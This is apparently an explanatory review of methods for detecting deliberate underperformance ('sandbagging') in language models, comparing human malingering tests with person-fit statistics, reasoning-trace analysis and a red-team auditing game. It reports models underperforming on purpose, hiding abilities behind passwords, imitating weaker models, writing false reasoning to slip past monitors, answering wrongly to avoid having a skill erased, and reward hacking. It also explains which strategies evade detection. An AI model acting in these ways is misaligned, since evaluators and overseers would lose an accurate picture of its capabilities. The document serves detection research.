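The researchers tested TRACE by training small models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. In one math setting, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number. TRACE scored close to 1, while a much larger model that read the traces for signs of hacking scored about 0.7. In a programming test, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model reading the traces scored below 0.1. Trace length wasn't useful for detecting hacking, because it changed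 in much the same way in hacking models and honest ones.

Overthinking also distorts TRACE, because TRACE measures the share of the trace that the model needed. Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens to reach the right answer. If it stops after 2,500, it has the answer 80% of the way through, and the area under the curve is about 0.2. If it keeps checking until 10,000 tokens, it has the answer 20% of the way through, and the area rises to about 0.8. The model then looks more like it cheated, although it needed the same amount of reasoning. An evaluator could avoid this by recording the number of tokens at which forced answers become reliably right, which is 2,000 in both cases.

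The method also works poorly when a model can guess the answer, as on multiple-choice questions, and it can't be used when there is no written reasoning to cut. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained to get low TRACE scores would learn to hide its shortcuts until the end of the trace, but they did not test this. They also mention a different approach that counts "deep-thinking tokens", those whose prediction keeps changing through the later layers of the network before it settles.

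TRACE is much less informative for failed items. If every forced answer is wrong, the area is zero whether the model lacked the ability, quit early or underperformed on purpose. A series of correct forced answers followed by a wrong final one would reveal more, since the model evidently could have answered correctly. But overthinking can produce this result too, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the solution to an easy puzzle and then explored wrong ones. And a sandbagging model might give wrong answers at every cut.

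## How do psychologists tell faked inability from the real thing?

Psychologists look for results that genuine inability would rarely produce. Someone who scores far below chance must know some of the answers, and someone who misses easy items but solves harder ones probably isn't trying on every item. These methods catch many clumsy fakers, but very low ability can look like a lack of effort, and someone who consistently fakes a lower limit can go undetected.

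Some people gain by appearing impaired, for example in an injury claim or a criminal trial. Psychologists call faking or exaggerating impairment for gain "malingering", and it is the human counterpart of sandbagging. Pearson's *Use of the VIP Test in Forensic Assessment*, a chapter from a test manual, cites a review of more than 30,000 cases, which estimated that people faked cognitive impairment in 29% of personal injury cases, 19% of criminal cases and 8% of medical cases.

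### Scoring worse than a guesser

Suppose a man says he remembers nothing of a list of words he has just read. The examiner shows him pairs of words, one from the list and one new, and makes him choose the one he saw. If he really remembers nothing, he will guess right about half the time. If he is wrong much more often than that, he must be recognising the right words and avoiding them.

On a test of 100 two-choice items, a guesser gets exactly k right with probability C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 100. Guessers score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

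| Score | Chance that a guesser scores this low or lower |
|---|---|
| 45 | 18% |
| 40 | 2.8% |
| 39 | 1.8% |
| 35 | 0.18% |
| 31 | 0.009% |

Pearson cites a score below 40 as an example of strong evidence that someone deliberately chose wrong answers. About one in 57 people who guessed at every item would score that low by luck, but few honest people have to guess that much, so false alarms should be even rarer.

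The method misses most fakers because few of them score this low. Suppose a woman knows 80 of the 100 answers and guesses the rest. If she deliberately misses 30 of the items she knows, she scores about 60. If she misses 40, she scores about 50, the same as someone who knows none of the answers. Her expected score falls below 40 only if she deliberately misses more than 50.

It also needs questions that a guesser can often get right. With ten choices per question, a guesser averages only 10 out of 100, which leaves little room to score below chance. On an open-ended math problem, a guesser scores close to zero, which leaves almost no room.

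### Adding a scale of difficulty

The Validity Indicator Profile (VIP), which the psychologist Richard Frederick published in 1997, combines forced choice with graded difficulty. Examiners give it alongside tests of mental ability to check whether they can trust those tests' results. According to Gamache's *Validity Indicator Profile resources*, one part has 100 picture puzzles, each with two possible answers. For each of the 78 words in the other part, the test-taker picks which of two options is closer in meaning. Examiners present the VIP as an ability test, tell people to guess when they don't know, and give no feedback.

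Easy and hard items come in random order, so a faker has to judge the difficulty of each one as it appears. The scoring program then sorts the answers from easiest to hardest and calculates the share correct for items 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on through the hardest ten. Pearson's *Validity Indicator Profile* calls the graph of these shares a performance curve. For an honest test-taker, it should start near 1.0 and fall to about 0.5 once the items exceed the person's ability. If someone knows the 60 easiest picture puzzles and guesses the rest, the curve stays at 1.0 up to the 51st point, falls over the next ten, and then stays near 0.5.

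This is an accuracy curve for one person. The VIP doesn't time the answers, so its measure of effort depends entirely on which items the person gets right.

Psychologists first use six numerical indicators to judge whether the performance is valid. The shape of the curve then helps them classify it as one of four response styles, each defined by the person's intention and how hard they worked.

| Response style | What the person was doing | Typical curve |
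|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Working hard to answer correctly | High, then a fall to chance |
| Inconsistent | Meaning to do well, but with lapses | A general fall, with unexpected errors on easier items |
| Irrelevant | Answering without regard to the questions | Near 0.5 throughout |
| Suppressed | Working hard to answer incorrectly | A long stretch well below 0.5 |

The inconsistent and irrelevant styles resemble early quitting, and the suppressed style resembles sandbagging. On the picture puzzles, a suppressed classification requires at least 20 consecutive points at 0.3 or lower. By the manual's estimate, purely random answers meet this rule about 6% of the time.

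Frederick's sample *Validity Indicator Profile Interpretive Report* describes a 48-year-old man who solved 31 of the 100 picture puzzles and whose curve stayed very low for 52 consecutive points. Picking the wrong answer takes the same ability as picking the right one, so the report uses the end of that stretch, at the 78th point among the harder puzzles, to estimate that his reasoning was at least average. On the word test he got 63 of 78 right, and the VIP classified him as compliant. A person can therefore fake on one kind of question and not on another, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that honest results in one subject extend to the next.

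People who aren't faking can also score below chance. Each of the eight hardest word items has a wrong answer designed to attract people who are trying. Honest volunteers averaged only 1.7 of the eight right, compared with 4.0 for random answers. An examiner has to know that the questions weren't misleading before treating a below-chance result as concealment.

### How often the VIP is right

In *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile*, Frederick and Crosby (2000) developed the test on 944 volunteers and 104 adults undergoing neuropsychological evaluation. They then checked it on a new sample of 152 volunteers, 61 people with brain injuries, 49 suspected malingerers and 100 sets of random answers. They asked 100 of the new volunteers to do their best and the other 52 to fake a believable impairment. The fakers could earn an extra $50 for their school by escaping detection.

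Gamache gives the results for the picture puzzles:

| Group | Share judged invalid |
|---|---|
| Honest volunteers | 7% |
| People with brain injuries | 26% |
| Suspected malingerers | 45% |
| Volunteers told to fake | 75% |
| Random answers | 100% |

Overall, the picture puzzles had a sensitivity of 73.5%, meaning they caught that share of the performances that should have been invalid, and a specificity of 85.7%, meaning they passed that share of the honest ones. For the words, sensitivity was 67.3% and specificity 83.1%. Pearson now gives 59% and 94% for the words. By these figures, the word test catches fewer fakers but also wrongly flags fewer honest people.

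The sensitivity figure for the picture puzzles is inflated because a third of the "invalid" performances were random answers from a computer. Without those, the VIP caught about 61 of 101 people, or 60%. Even the 60% is uncertain, since nobody knew which of the 49 suspected malingerers were really faking. The researchers had put them in that group because they failed a screening test or a clinician thought they were likely to malinger.

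An invalid result is also stronger evidence of faking when faking is more common. If the published figures for the picture puzzles hold, about two-thirds of invalid results will come from fakers when 29% of test-takers are faking, but less than a third will when 8% are. *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* supports a "borderline" category between pass and fail, and Gamache advises against relying on the VIP alone.

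### When real inability looks like not trying

The VIP does worst with people who have an intellectual disability. *Use of VIP test for persons with mental retardation* (Frederick, 1997) reports on 40 people with IQs between 54 and 75. Frederick saw no reason to think they hadn't cooperated. The table compares their average scores with those of the other groups.

| Group | Picture puzzles (out of 100) | Words (out of 78) |
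|---|---|---|
| Honest volunteers | 87.6 | 64.5 |
| People with brain injuries | 78.6 | 58.1 |
| Suspected malingerers | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Volunteers told to fake | 63.7 | 49.4 |
| People with intellectual disability | 56.7 | 45.6 |
| Random answers | 50.8 | 39.3 |

The people with intellectual disability scored lower than the volunteers who were faking, and not far above chance. The VIP classified only 20% of them as compliant on the picture puzzles and 25% on the words. On the words, it classified half of them as irrelevant responders, as if they had ignored the questions.

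Low ability can produce such scores even with full effort. Someone who knows 13 of the picture puzzles and guesses the other 87 will average about 56.5. Since luck alone moves a score by about five points, the total isn't enough to reliably tell this person from someone who answers at random.

Frederick suspects that some of them also stopped trying. Because the hard items are mixed in with the easy ones, a person may fail the first few, assume the rest are hopeless, and answer them at random. Low ability would then be causing the early quitting, which fits Brehm and Self's theory that people cut their effort when a task looks impossible. Frederick suggests that examiners could point to each item in turn and tell people they can guess, which might raise both their scores and their chance of a compliant result.

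The below-chance rule performed better than the rest of the test. The VIP classified nobody in this group as suppressed on the picture puzzles and only one person on the words, a result that Frederick attributes to random answering. Being unable to solve the problems can lower a score to chance, but a score far below chance must have another cause.

Both Frederick and the publisher advise against using the VIP on people with a known intellectual disability. That safeguard relies on records from outside the test. Frederick considers the VIP appropriate for people who score very poorly and have no history of intellectual disability, although an undiagnosed disability could give the same result. Evaluators of a new AI model may be in a similar position, because they often have no independent record of what it can do.

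### Counting dots

The Dot Counting Test, which André Rey devised in 1941, measures time as well as accuracy. *Dot Counting Test* (Merker, Wingate and Podell, 2018) describes the test's 12 cards. Six show an odd number of scattered dots. The other six show dots in organised patterns, each with one more dot than its scattered counterpart. The test-taker counts the dots on each card as quickly as possible.

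More dots take longer to count, so an honest person's time should rise with the number of dots in each set. Plotting time against the number of dots gives a true effort curve, because the difficulty scale doesn't depend on anyone's performance. An honest person should also count grouped dots faster, since four groups of four are easier to count than 16 scattered dots. Merker and colleagues explain that examiners suspect poor effort when grouped dots take as long as scattered ones or lead to more errors.

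Both comparisons are useful because a faker may preserve one pattern and spoil the other. Suppose an honest person needs 8 seconds to count 15 scattered dots and 4 seconds to count 16 grouped ones. A faker who adds 10 seconds to every card will take 18 and 14 seconds. The faker's times still rise with the number of dots, but the grouped card now takes 78% as long as the scattered one instead of 50%.

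The usual score, the E-score, makes little use of these patterns. It adds the average time for each set to the number of errors, and examiners compare the total with a cut-off. In *Cross-validation of the Dot Counting Test in a large sample* (2018), researchers compared 142 patients whose results they judged credible with 335 whose results they judged not credible. The original cut-off of 17 had a specificity of 96.5% but a sensitivity of only 52.8%. Lowering it to 13.8 raised sensitivity to 70.0% and kept specificity at 90% or more. Sensitivity also varied with the condition claimed, at 90.6% for psychosis and 55.8% for mild brain injury.

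Slowness alone is weak evidence of faking. Soble, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *The Dot Counting Test adds up*, studied 77 veterans, 20 of whom had failed other validity tests. Among the other 57, those with cognitive impairments counted more slowly than those without but made about as many errors. The 20 who had failed were slower and made more errors.

These fakers spent more time on the task than honest people did, so the time they spent didn't measure how hard they were trying to succeed. A high token count could mislead an evaluator in the same way if a sandbagging model wrote a long trace to make its failure convincing.

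### Answering too fast to have read the question

Many people who underperform have no wish to look impaired. They are taking a test that has no consequences for them, and they click through it. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, proposed a way to detect this on computer-based tests. For each item they set a threshold, which is roughly the shortest time in which someone could read the question and consider an answer. Anything faster counts as a rapid guess. The score is

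RTE = (1/k) Σ SBᵢ

where k is the number of items and SBᵢ is 1 if the person spent at least the threshold time on item i, and 0 otherwise. Someone who rushes 9 of 60 items has a response-time effort of 51/60, or 0.85. Wise and Kong found that rapid guesses were right about as often as chance would predict, which supports the idea that the test-takers hadn't worked on those questions.

The measure doesn't use the answers, so it can show that a failed item was barely attempted. It also identifies which items the person rushed, so an examiner can set those aside without discarding the whole test. But a faker who waits before choosing a wrong answer gets a perfect score of 1. A rapid guess also doesn't show whether the person could have solved the problem, since people may rush items that look hopeless.

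For a reasoning model, a rapid guess might be an answer with a trace too short to contain a real attempt. A minimum trace length would be harder to set than a minimum response time for people, who always need time to read the question. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, the model could answer some questions almost as well with no trace.

### What the tests take for granted

The cut-offs all come from people whom researchers believed to be trying, and may not suit other populations. In a study of 53 patients, listed in the International Neuropsychological Society's *Poster Session 11 Program Schedule*, Hispanic patients had an average E-score of 12.1 on the Dot Counting Test, compared with 7.2 for the others. All 53 had passed a separate check for poor effort. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off of 13.8 would flag about 30% of these Hispanic patients and almost none of the others.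 But *Feigning Cognitive Symptoms after TBI* (Schmitt-Monreal, 2017) cites a study of healthy Spanish participants in which language and culture made no difference.

Norms for AI models would be harder to obtain. Researchers can ask human volunteers to do their best and have some reason to believe they will, but an evaluator who assembles a comparison group of models has to assume that none of them is sandbagging or quitting early.

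The VIP also assumes that items are hard for everyone in roughly the same order. A chemist with a limited everyday vocabulary might know several of the hard words and miss some easy ones, which would make the curve look inconsistent. AI models may differ much more from the human order. GPT-5, for instance, always solved some of METR's tasks and always failed others that take people about as long. An evaluator who sorted items by human difficulty could therefore mistake gaps in ability for lapses in effort.

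The tests work best on fakers who misjudge what real impairment looks like. Schmitt-Monreal cites evidence that people faking a brain injury usually overestimate how slowly real patients respond. Coaching doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. In Schmitt-Monreal's own experiment, 53 students received information on how to fake a brain injury and 61 did not, and the Dot Counting Test worked equally well on both groups.

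A faker who knew the order of difficulty could be much harder to detect. Someone able to solve 80 of the VIP's picture puzzles could answer the 40 easiest correctly and guess on the other 60. Their expected score would be 70, and their curve would look like that of an honest person with less ability. Frederick's sample report warns that a compliant curve does not guarantee best effort. A person would struggle to rank 100 shuffled puzzles during the test, but a language model might judge their difficulty more accurately. Researchers have therefore had to test separately whether below-chance scores and difficulty profiles expose models that underperform on purpose.

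## Do difficulty profiles expose language models that underperform on purpose?

Difficulty profiles can expose a language model that underperforms clumsily or on only some items, but not one that faithfully copies a weaker model, because the copy has an honest model's profile. Most of the successful detections involved models that researchers had told to do badly, which are probably easier to catch than models trained to hide an ability.

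A difficulty profile is the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers across items of graded difficulty. The accuracy curve summarizes this pattern.

### Underperforming on instruction

Much of this research goes back to *AI Sandbagging*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its experiments, in which the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then missed questions that it readily answered under control instructions.

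Taylor and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models can adjust their performance to approximate less capable systems. Cacioli (2026) writes in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* that it also showed that a model or the people running it could shape its scores at will. Cacioli adds that van der Weij and colleagues proposed detecting this by looking at accuracy as a function of item difficulty.

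Summerfield and colleagues distinguish between a model's capability to do something when told to and its propensity to do it unprompted. Experiments that instruct models to underperform are mainly evidence of capability. They may also make detection look easier than it is, since a model following a short instruction has had no practice at faking poor performance.

### Looking for scores below chance

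A model that can identify the correct answers and avoids them should score below chance, as some people who fake poor performance do. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, and had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

In one condition, Cacioli told the models to deliberately underperform and act like a much weaker model. The preregistered plan required at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject to score significantly below 10%, the guessing rate. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

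Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction. They gave the same answer as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama obeyed by favouring certain letters. Cacioli measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 to 0.793, and 58% of its answers were E or F. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

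Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When Cacioli prompted them to choose the least likely option, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. Instructing them to "deliberately underperform" did not lead them to find the right answer and avoid it.

Llama's preference for E might have come from the way the test's writers arranged the options, so Cacioli repeated the experiment with the options rotated. Under the instruction to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With the options rotated, it got 72.1% of questions right when the answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. However, the preregistered test of individual questions was inconclusive because Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3% of them, short of Cacioli's 50% threshold. The preference is clear in the totals but doesn't predict the answer to a particular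 question very well.

More capable models sometimes score below chance on easy questions. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave models a document warning that a high score would lead the developers to erase the skill being tested. Another AI model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more persuasive. On multiple-choice sums, where guessing among four options would get 25%, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy then fell from 97.8% to 4.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 98.2% to 8.3%.

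The same treatment had less effect on harder tests. GPT-4o-mini still got 39.8% of grade-school word problems right and 68.2% of questions on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. If these results came from a single exam, accuracy would rise with difficulty, and no evaluator would mistake that for honest failure. The model often wrote that it would answer wrongly and then gave the right answer. On MMLU, it did this on 78% of the questions it had answered correctly under a harmless version of the document.

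A plainer warning hardly changed the models' scores, so Chaudhary argues that they were protecting themselves rather than following orders. But at least one of the rewritten documents contained a direct instruction not to exceed 10% accuracy, so obedience could explain part of the result.

### Does accuracy still follow difficulty?

A model that answers by letter position may still be taking the questions into account. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six different instructions to do badly on the same 2,000 questions. For each instruction, Cacioli calculated the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model got it right. A clearly negative correlation means the model still does better on easier questions, while one near zero means its accuracy is unrelated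 to difficulty.

The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.971 | – |
| A vague instruction to do badly | 29.9% | 0.922 | −0.57 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 0.696 | −0.37 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | −0.18 |
| Work out the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | +0.07 |

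The correlation showed that Llama was still responding to the questions even when it strongly favoured one letter. When told to underperform deliberately, it chose E about half the time, but the correlation was still −0.37. That corresponds to getting about 41% of the questions it had answered correctly when honest right, and about 10% of the others. An evaluator who looked only at entropy would discard these answers as meaningless. Across the six instructions, the entropy check and the difficulty check agreed only half the time.

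Llama-3-8B behaved most crudely under the most elaborate instruction, which asked it to work out the right answer and then avoid it. It chose the letter I for 99.9% of the questions, and it also chose I when Cacioli showed it no question at all.

The vague instruction is the most troubling for detection. Llama's accuracy fell by more than eight points, but it still chose the answer letters almost evenly and did better on easier questions, so neither check would have flagged the underperformance.

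The difficulty measure is also a weakness because Cacioli took it from each model's own honest answers, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging doesn't have answers known to be honest. Each model answered each question only once, so a question counted as easy if the model got it right and hard if it got it wrong. Averaging the difficulty over both models barely changed the correlations, but the two models are closely related.

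### Scoring an improbable pattern

Person-fit statistics avoid this problem by taking each item's difficulty from other test-takers. One of the most widely used is l_z, which Drasgow and colleagues introduced in 1985. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives the calculation. It begins with the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern of answers:

l = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

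Here xᵢ is 1 if the test-taker got item i right and 0 if not, and Pᵢ is the probability of a right answer for someone of the estimated ability. The statistic then compares l with its expected value and divides the difference by its standard deviation:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is much less probable than the patterns such a test-taker usually produces.

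For example, a test might have six items with difficulties of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, each with a discrimination of 1. A model that solves any three of them has an estimated ability of 0. Under the two-parameter formula, its chances of solving the six items are 95%, 88%, 73%, 27%, 12% and 5%. The log-likelihood of its answers, l, has an expected value of −2.28 and a standard deviation of 1.43.

| Items solved (1 is the easiest) | Probability of this exact pattern | l_z |
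|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 38% | +0.9 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 5% | −0.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.7% | −1.9 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.0002% | −7.5 |

All four models score 50%, so we can't distinguish them by total score. The model that solves only the three hardest items is almost certainly not giving its best on the easy ones, unless the difficulty scale is wrong for that model. The model that misses only the easiest item and the two hardest is suspicious but could be honest, because one careless slip on a six-item test can produce this pattern.

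Sinharay warns that l_z doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when ability is estimated from the same answers. Its spread is smaller, so the usual cut-offs flag too few test-takers. Sinharay gives a correction, but an evaluator can also set the cut-off from the l_z scores of models believed to be honest.

### Person-fit on a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on sandbagging with 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They estimated the items' difficulties from their large sample of language models. They used ordinary models to set the cut-off and flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, which wrongly flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. On a standard bell curve, the lowest 10% falls below −1.28, so the l_z values seem to be less spread out. The test did not use any information about the suspect model's normal behavior.

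HarmBench measures refusal rather than problem solving, so refusing counts as the correct response, and a difficult item is one that few models refuse. To simulate sandbagging, the researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction masked the models' usual willingness to help with harmful requests and raised their scores.

Some models changed their behaviour on every item, some only in the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

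| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 31 | 28 (90%) |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 30 | 29 (97%) |
| Every item | 31 | 11 (35%) |

Person-fit detects selective sandbagging well because a model that suddenly refuses difficult items while still complying with easier ones produces an improbable pattern of answers. When a model becomes stricter on every item, its estimated ability rises (by a median of 1.69), but its pattern of answers usually stays plausible, so it looks like an honest model that is strict by nature.

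Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate could catch most of these models. A 40-item retest flagged 84% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour everywhere. Using both tests together detected 94–97% of runs of every kind. But the comparison needs an earlier estimate made while the model was behaving normally.

As with the VIP, a flag is weaker evidence of faking when faking is rare. If 5 of 100 models were sandbagging selectively, person-fit would flag about all five, along with nine or ten honest models. Adding the ability comparison could only increase the number of honest models flagged.

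Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch than models fine-tuned to sandbag. Their results also don't show how well person-fit would work on math or programming. Any model can refuse a request, but it can't solve a problem beyond its ability, so refusals and right answers may produce quite different patterns.

### Honest models with strange profiles

Ordinary models often have unusual difficulty profiles on exam questions, even when they haven't been told to underperform. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice medical questions sorted into five levels of difficulty. OpenAI's codex-mini, one of the best models in the study, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of those at the next level. A small programming model got 9.6% of easy questions and 13.7% of medium ones right.

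For at least 30 of the 71 models, performance stayed the same or rose at some step up in difficulty. Most of the rises were smaller than three percentage points and could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger ones may come from models responding to familiar wording or formats, though they leave the cause open.

They also calculated a person-fit statistic for each model in each medical topic. It flagged models of every ability, but weak models had the most improbable answer patterns. Many of the weak models it flagged had solved at least three questions that fewer than 20% of models got right.

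Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. With a discrimination of 1, the two-parameter formula gives a model of ability −1 a 5% chance on an item of difficulty 2, but a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Because the formula ignores guessing, a few lucky answers can make an honest weak model look like a strong one missing easy items on purpose. The VIP has the same problem with people of low ability.

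An evaluator could reduce this problem by using questions that are hard to guess, or a formula that includes a minimum chance of success. Neither change would help with a model whose strengths don't match the usual order of difficulty.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection methods against a red team that was trying to defeat them. The red team prepared five models and designed two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three did not underperform on purpose. A blue team then had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

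The tests included graduate-level science questions, programming, and finding hidden codes in computer systems. The red team chose some hard tests because mistakes on hard problems look more natural. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activity inside the models. It could compare each suspect model with a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other suspects. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

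| Model | What it was really doing | Blue team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hidden-code test | 93% |
| Baobab | Answering honestly | 92% |
| Maple | Answering honestly | 91% |
| Yew | Answering honestly | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly, and it was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. In a second phase, when it was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The rules may have exaggerated its estimates, because to win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

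Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, and its mistakes looked natural. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8. The weaker model made the same mistake and answered 6. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11.

The red team expected Cedar's broad underperformance to look less suspicious than a sharp drop on one test. The blue team used AI agents to look for behaviour and capability profiles that were strange compared with the known honest model, and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

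Trying different prompts didn't help either. The blue team hoped that a sandbagging model would improve much more than an honest one, but some honest models gained more than Cedar did, even from prompts unrelated to the task. Measurements of Cedar's internal activity did point to deception, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the blue team used for comparison. The red team had padded it with layers that did nothing, so that it seemed larger. The blue team expected the suspects to be more capable than the small model and took Yew's ordinary failures as a sign of sandbagging. Baobab fell under suspicion partly because an AI agent thought its score of 49.9% was too close to 50% to be natural.

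In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no honest ones. From the two games, Taylor and colleagues concluded that a model imitating a real weaker model is harder to detect than one that fails because it was instructed to underperform. The instructed models in the other experiments were therefore probably easy to detect.

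The game involved only ten models and one blue team, so we can't infer from it how often such methods fail in general. But it shows that imitation can defeat a determined group of evaluators.

### A faithful imitation has an honest profile

The main objection to detecting sandbagging from a difficulty profile is that a strong model can successfully imitate a weaker one. Suppose a strong model gives each possible answer to each item exactly as often as a weaker model would. Any statistic calculated from its answers will then have the same distribution as it does for the weaker model. A person-fit test that flags 10% of honest weak models will also flag 10% of perfect copies, so a flag would not help the evaluator distinguish the two.

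Nobody applied person-fit analysis to Cedar. A real imitation is never perfect, so a large enough test might reveal small differences between the suspect and the weaker model it imitates. But the evaluator would need to know which weaker model to compare the suspect with, and a small difference from one honest model might just mean the suspect is a different honest model.

A model can also fake a lower limit without copying anyone, as can a person who knows the VIP's order of difficulty. In the six-item example, a model that could solve everything but answered only the three easiest items correctly would have an l_z of +0.9, the highest possible for that score. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes model organisms designed to behave this way. They search code for security flaws and withhold the ones that are hard to find.

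Small models that are only told to imitate a weaker model do it badly. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama-3-8B scored within the expected range of 5–20%, but it chose the same letter for 53% of the questions. Cedar's success shows that larger models can learn to do much better.

### Has anyone compared effort curves?

No published study appears to have compared the effort curves of sandbagging models with those of models that fail because they lack the ability. The experiments above looked mainly at answers. Other detection research has concentrated on what models write and on their internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reviews that research and lists monitoring of written reasoning and probes of internal activity as the detection methods.

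Researchers often identify sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a capability that may be unknown. It therefore counts a wrong answer as sandbagged only if another AI model reads the full transcript and judges that the mistake was deliberate. This method doesn't work when the reasoning is hidden or false. Cacioli cites a study in which frontier models, by inventing false reasoning, sandbagged without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning 16–36% of the time.

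The closest thing to an effort comparison is an appendix to Chaudhary's paper. It looks at cases where a model planned to answer wrongly, and compares the length of its reasoning when it did so with the length when it gave the right answer anyway. On sums, GPT-4o-mini averaged 260 words when it answered wrongly and 259 when it answered correctly. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 478 and 427. The tests showed no consistent pattern. Both groups consist of models trying to sandbag, so the comparison doesn't show how they differ from models that try to answer correctly and fail.

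Effort might reveal a model that sandbags carelessly. In one of Chaudhary's examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly added 385 and 898, noted that the right option was D, and then chose A to protect itself. A model that solves each problem before giving a wrong answer does at least as much work as one that answers honestly, so it might have a weak model's accuracy curve and a strong model's effort curve.

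This prediction is untested, and a good imitation could make it fail too. Cedar reproduced both the weaker model's written working and its wrong answers, so its responses may have been about as long as the weaker model's.

A direct test would give a password-locked model items of graded difficulty. Researchers would record its effort and accuracy with and without the password, and do the same for the honest weaker model it imitates. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so others could run this experiment now. But both of their sandbagging models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, so the results might not apply to models that write long reasoning traces before answering.

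## Does making the model try harder settle the question?

If making a model try harder raises its accuracy curve, the earlier test underestimated what the model can do. If the curve doesn't move, the model may lack the ability, or the intervention may not have removed whatever was holding it back. Neither result shows that the model has reached the highest score it could.

Each explanation for a failure predicts a different response to each intervention, at least in simple cases.

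| Intervention | If the model lacks the ability | If it quits early | If it is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it reason for longer | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Remove the reason to look weak | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises, if the model believes it |
| Fine-tune it on a correct demonstration | Small rise at most | Possible rise | Large rise |
| Add random noise to its weights | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may rise |

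Real models don't always follow these predictions.

### Choosing the budget at random

Failed attempts often run long, but this doesn't tell an evaluator what a model would do with more or less room to work. Wang's proposed budget experiment would. The evaluator takes one model and one item, and randomly assigns repeated runs to different token budgets. The sampling settings stay fixed, and every run has to give its final answer in the same way, whether it finishes on its own or reaches the limit. The experiment estimates

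p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

B is the token budget, and do(B = b) means the evaluator set it to b. Sorting runs by the length they happened to reach can give very different results.

Extra tokens can improve a model's accuracy even when most of its long runs fail. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times with a large budget. Sixty runs finish within 10,000 tokens, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other 40 run longer, and 12 of those (30%) are right. If only two of those 40 would have given the right answer when stopped at 10,000 tokens, a cap at that point would cut overall accuracy from 60% to 50%.

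Wang reads a rise in accuracy with the budget as a sign that further computation helps on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text is adding little. Wang has not run the experiment. In the worked model described earlier, tripling the effort raised accuracy from 20% to 49% for the uncapped agent and from 20% to 29% for the capped one. An evaluator would need about 40 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger rise at the usual 5% significance level, and about 360 to detect the smaller one. A few extra attempts that bring no improvement are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

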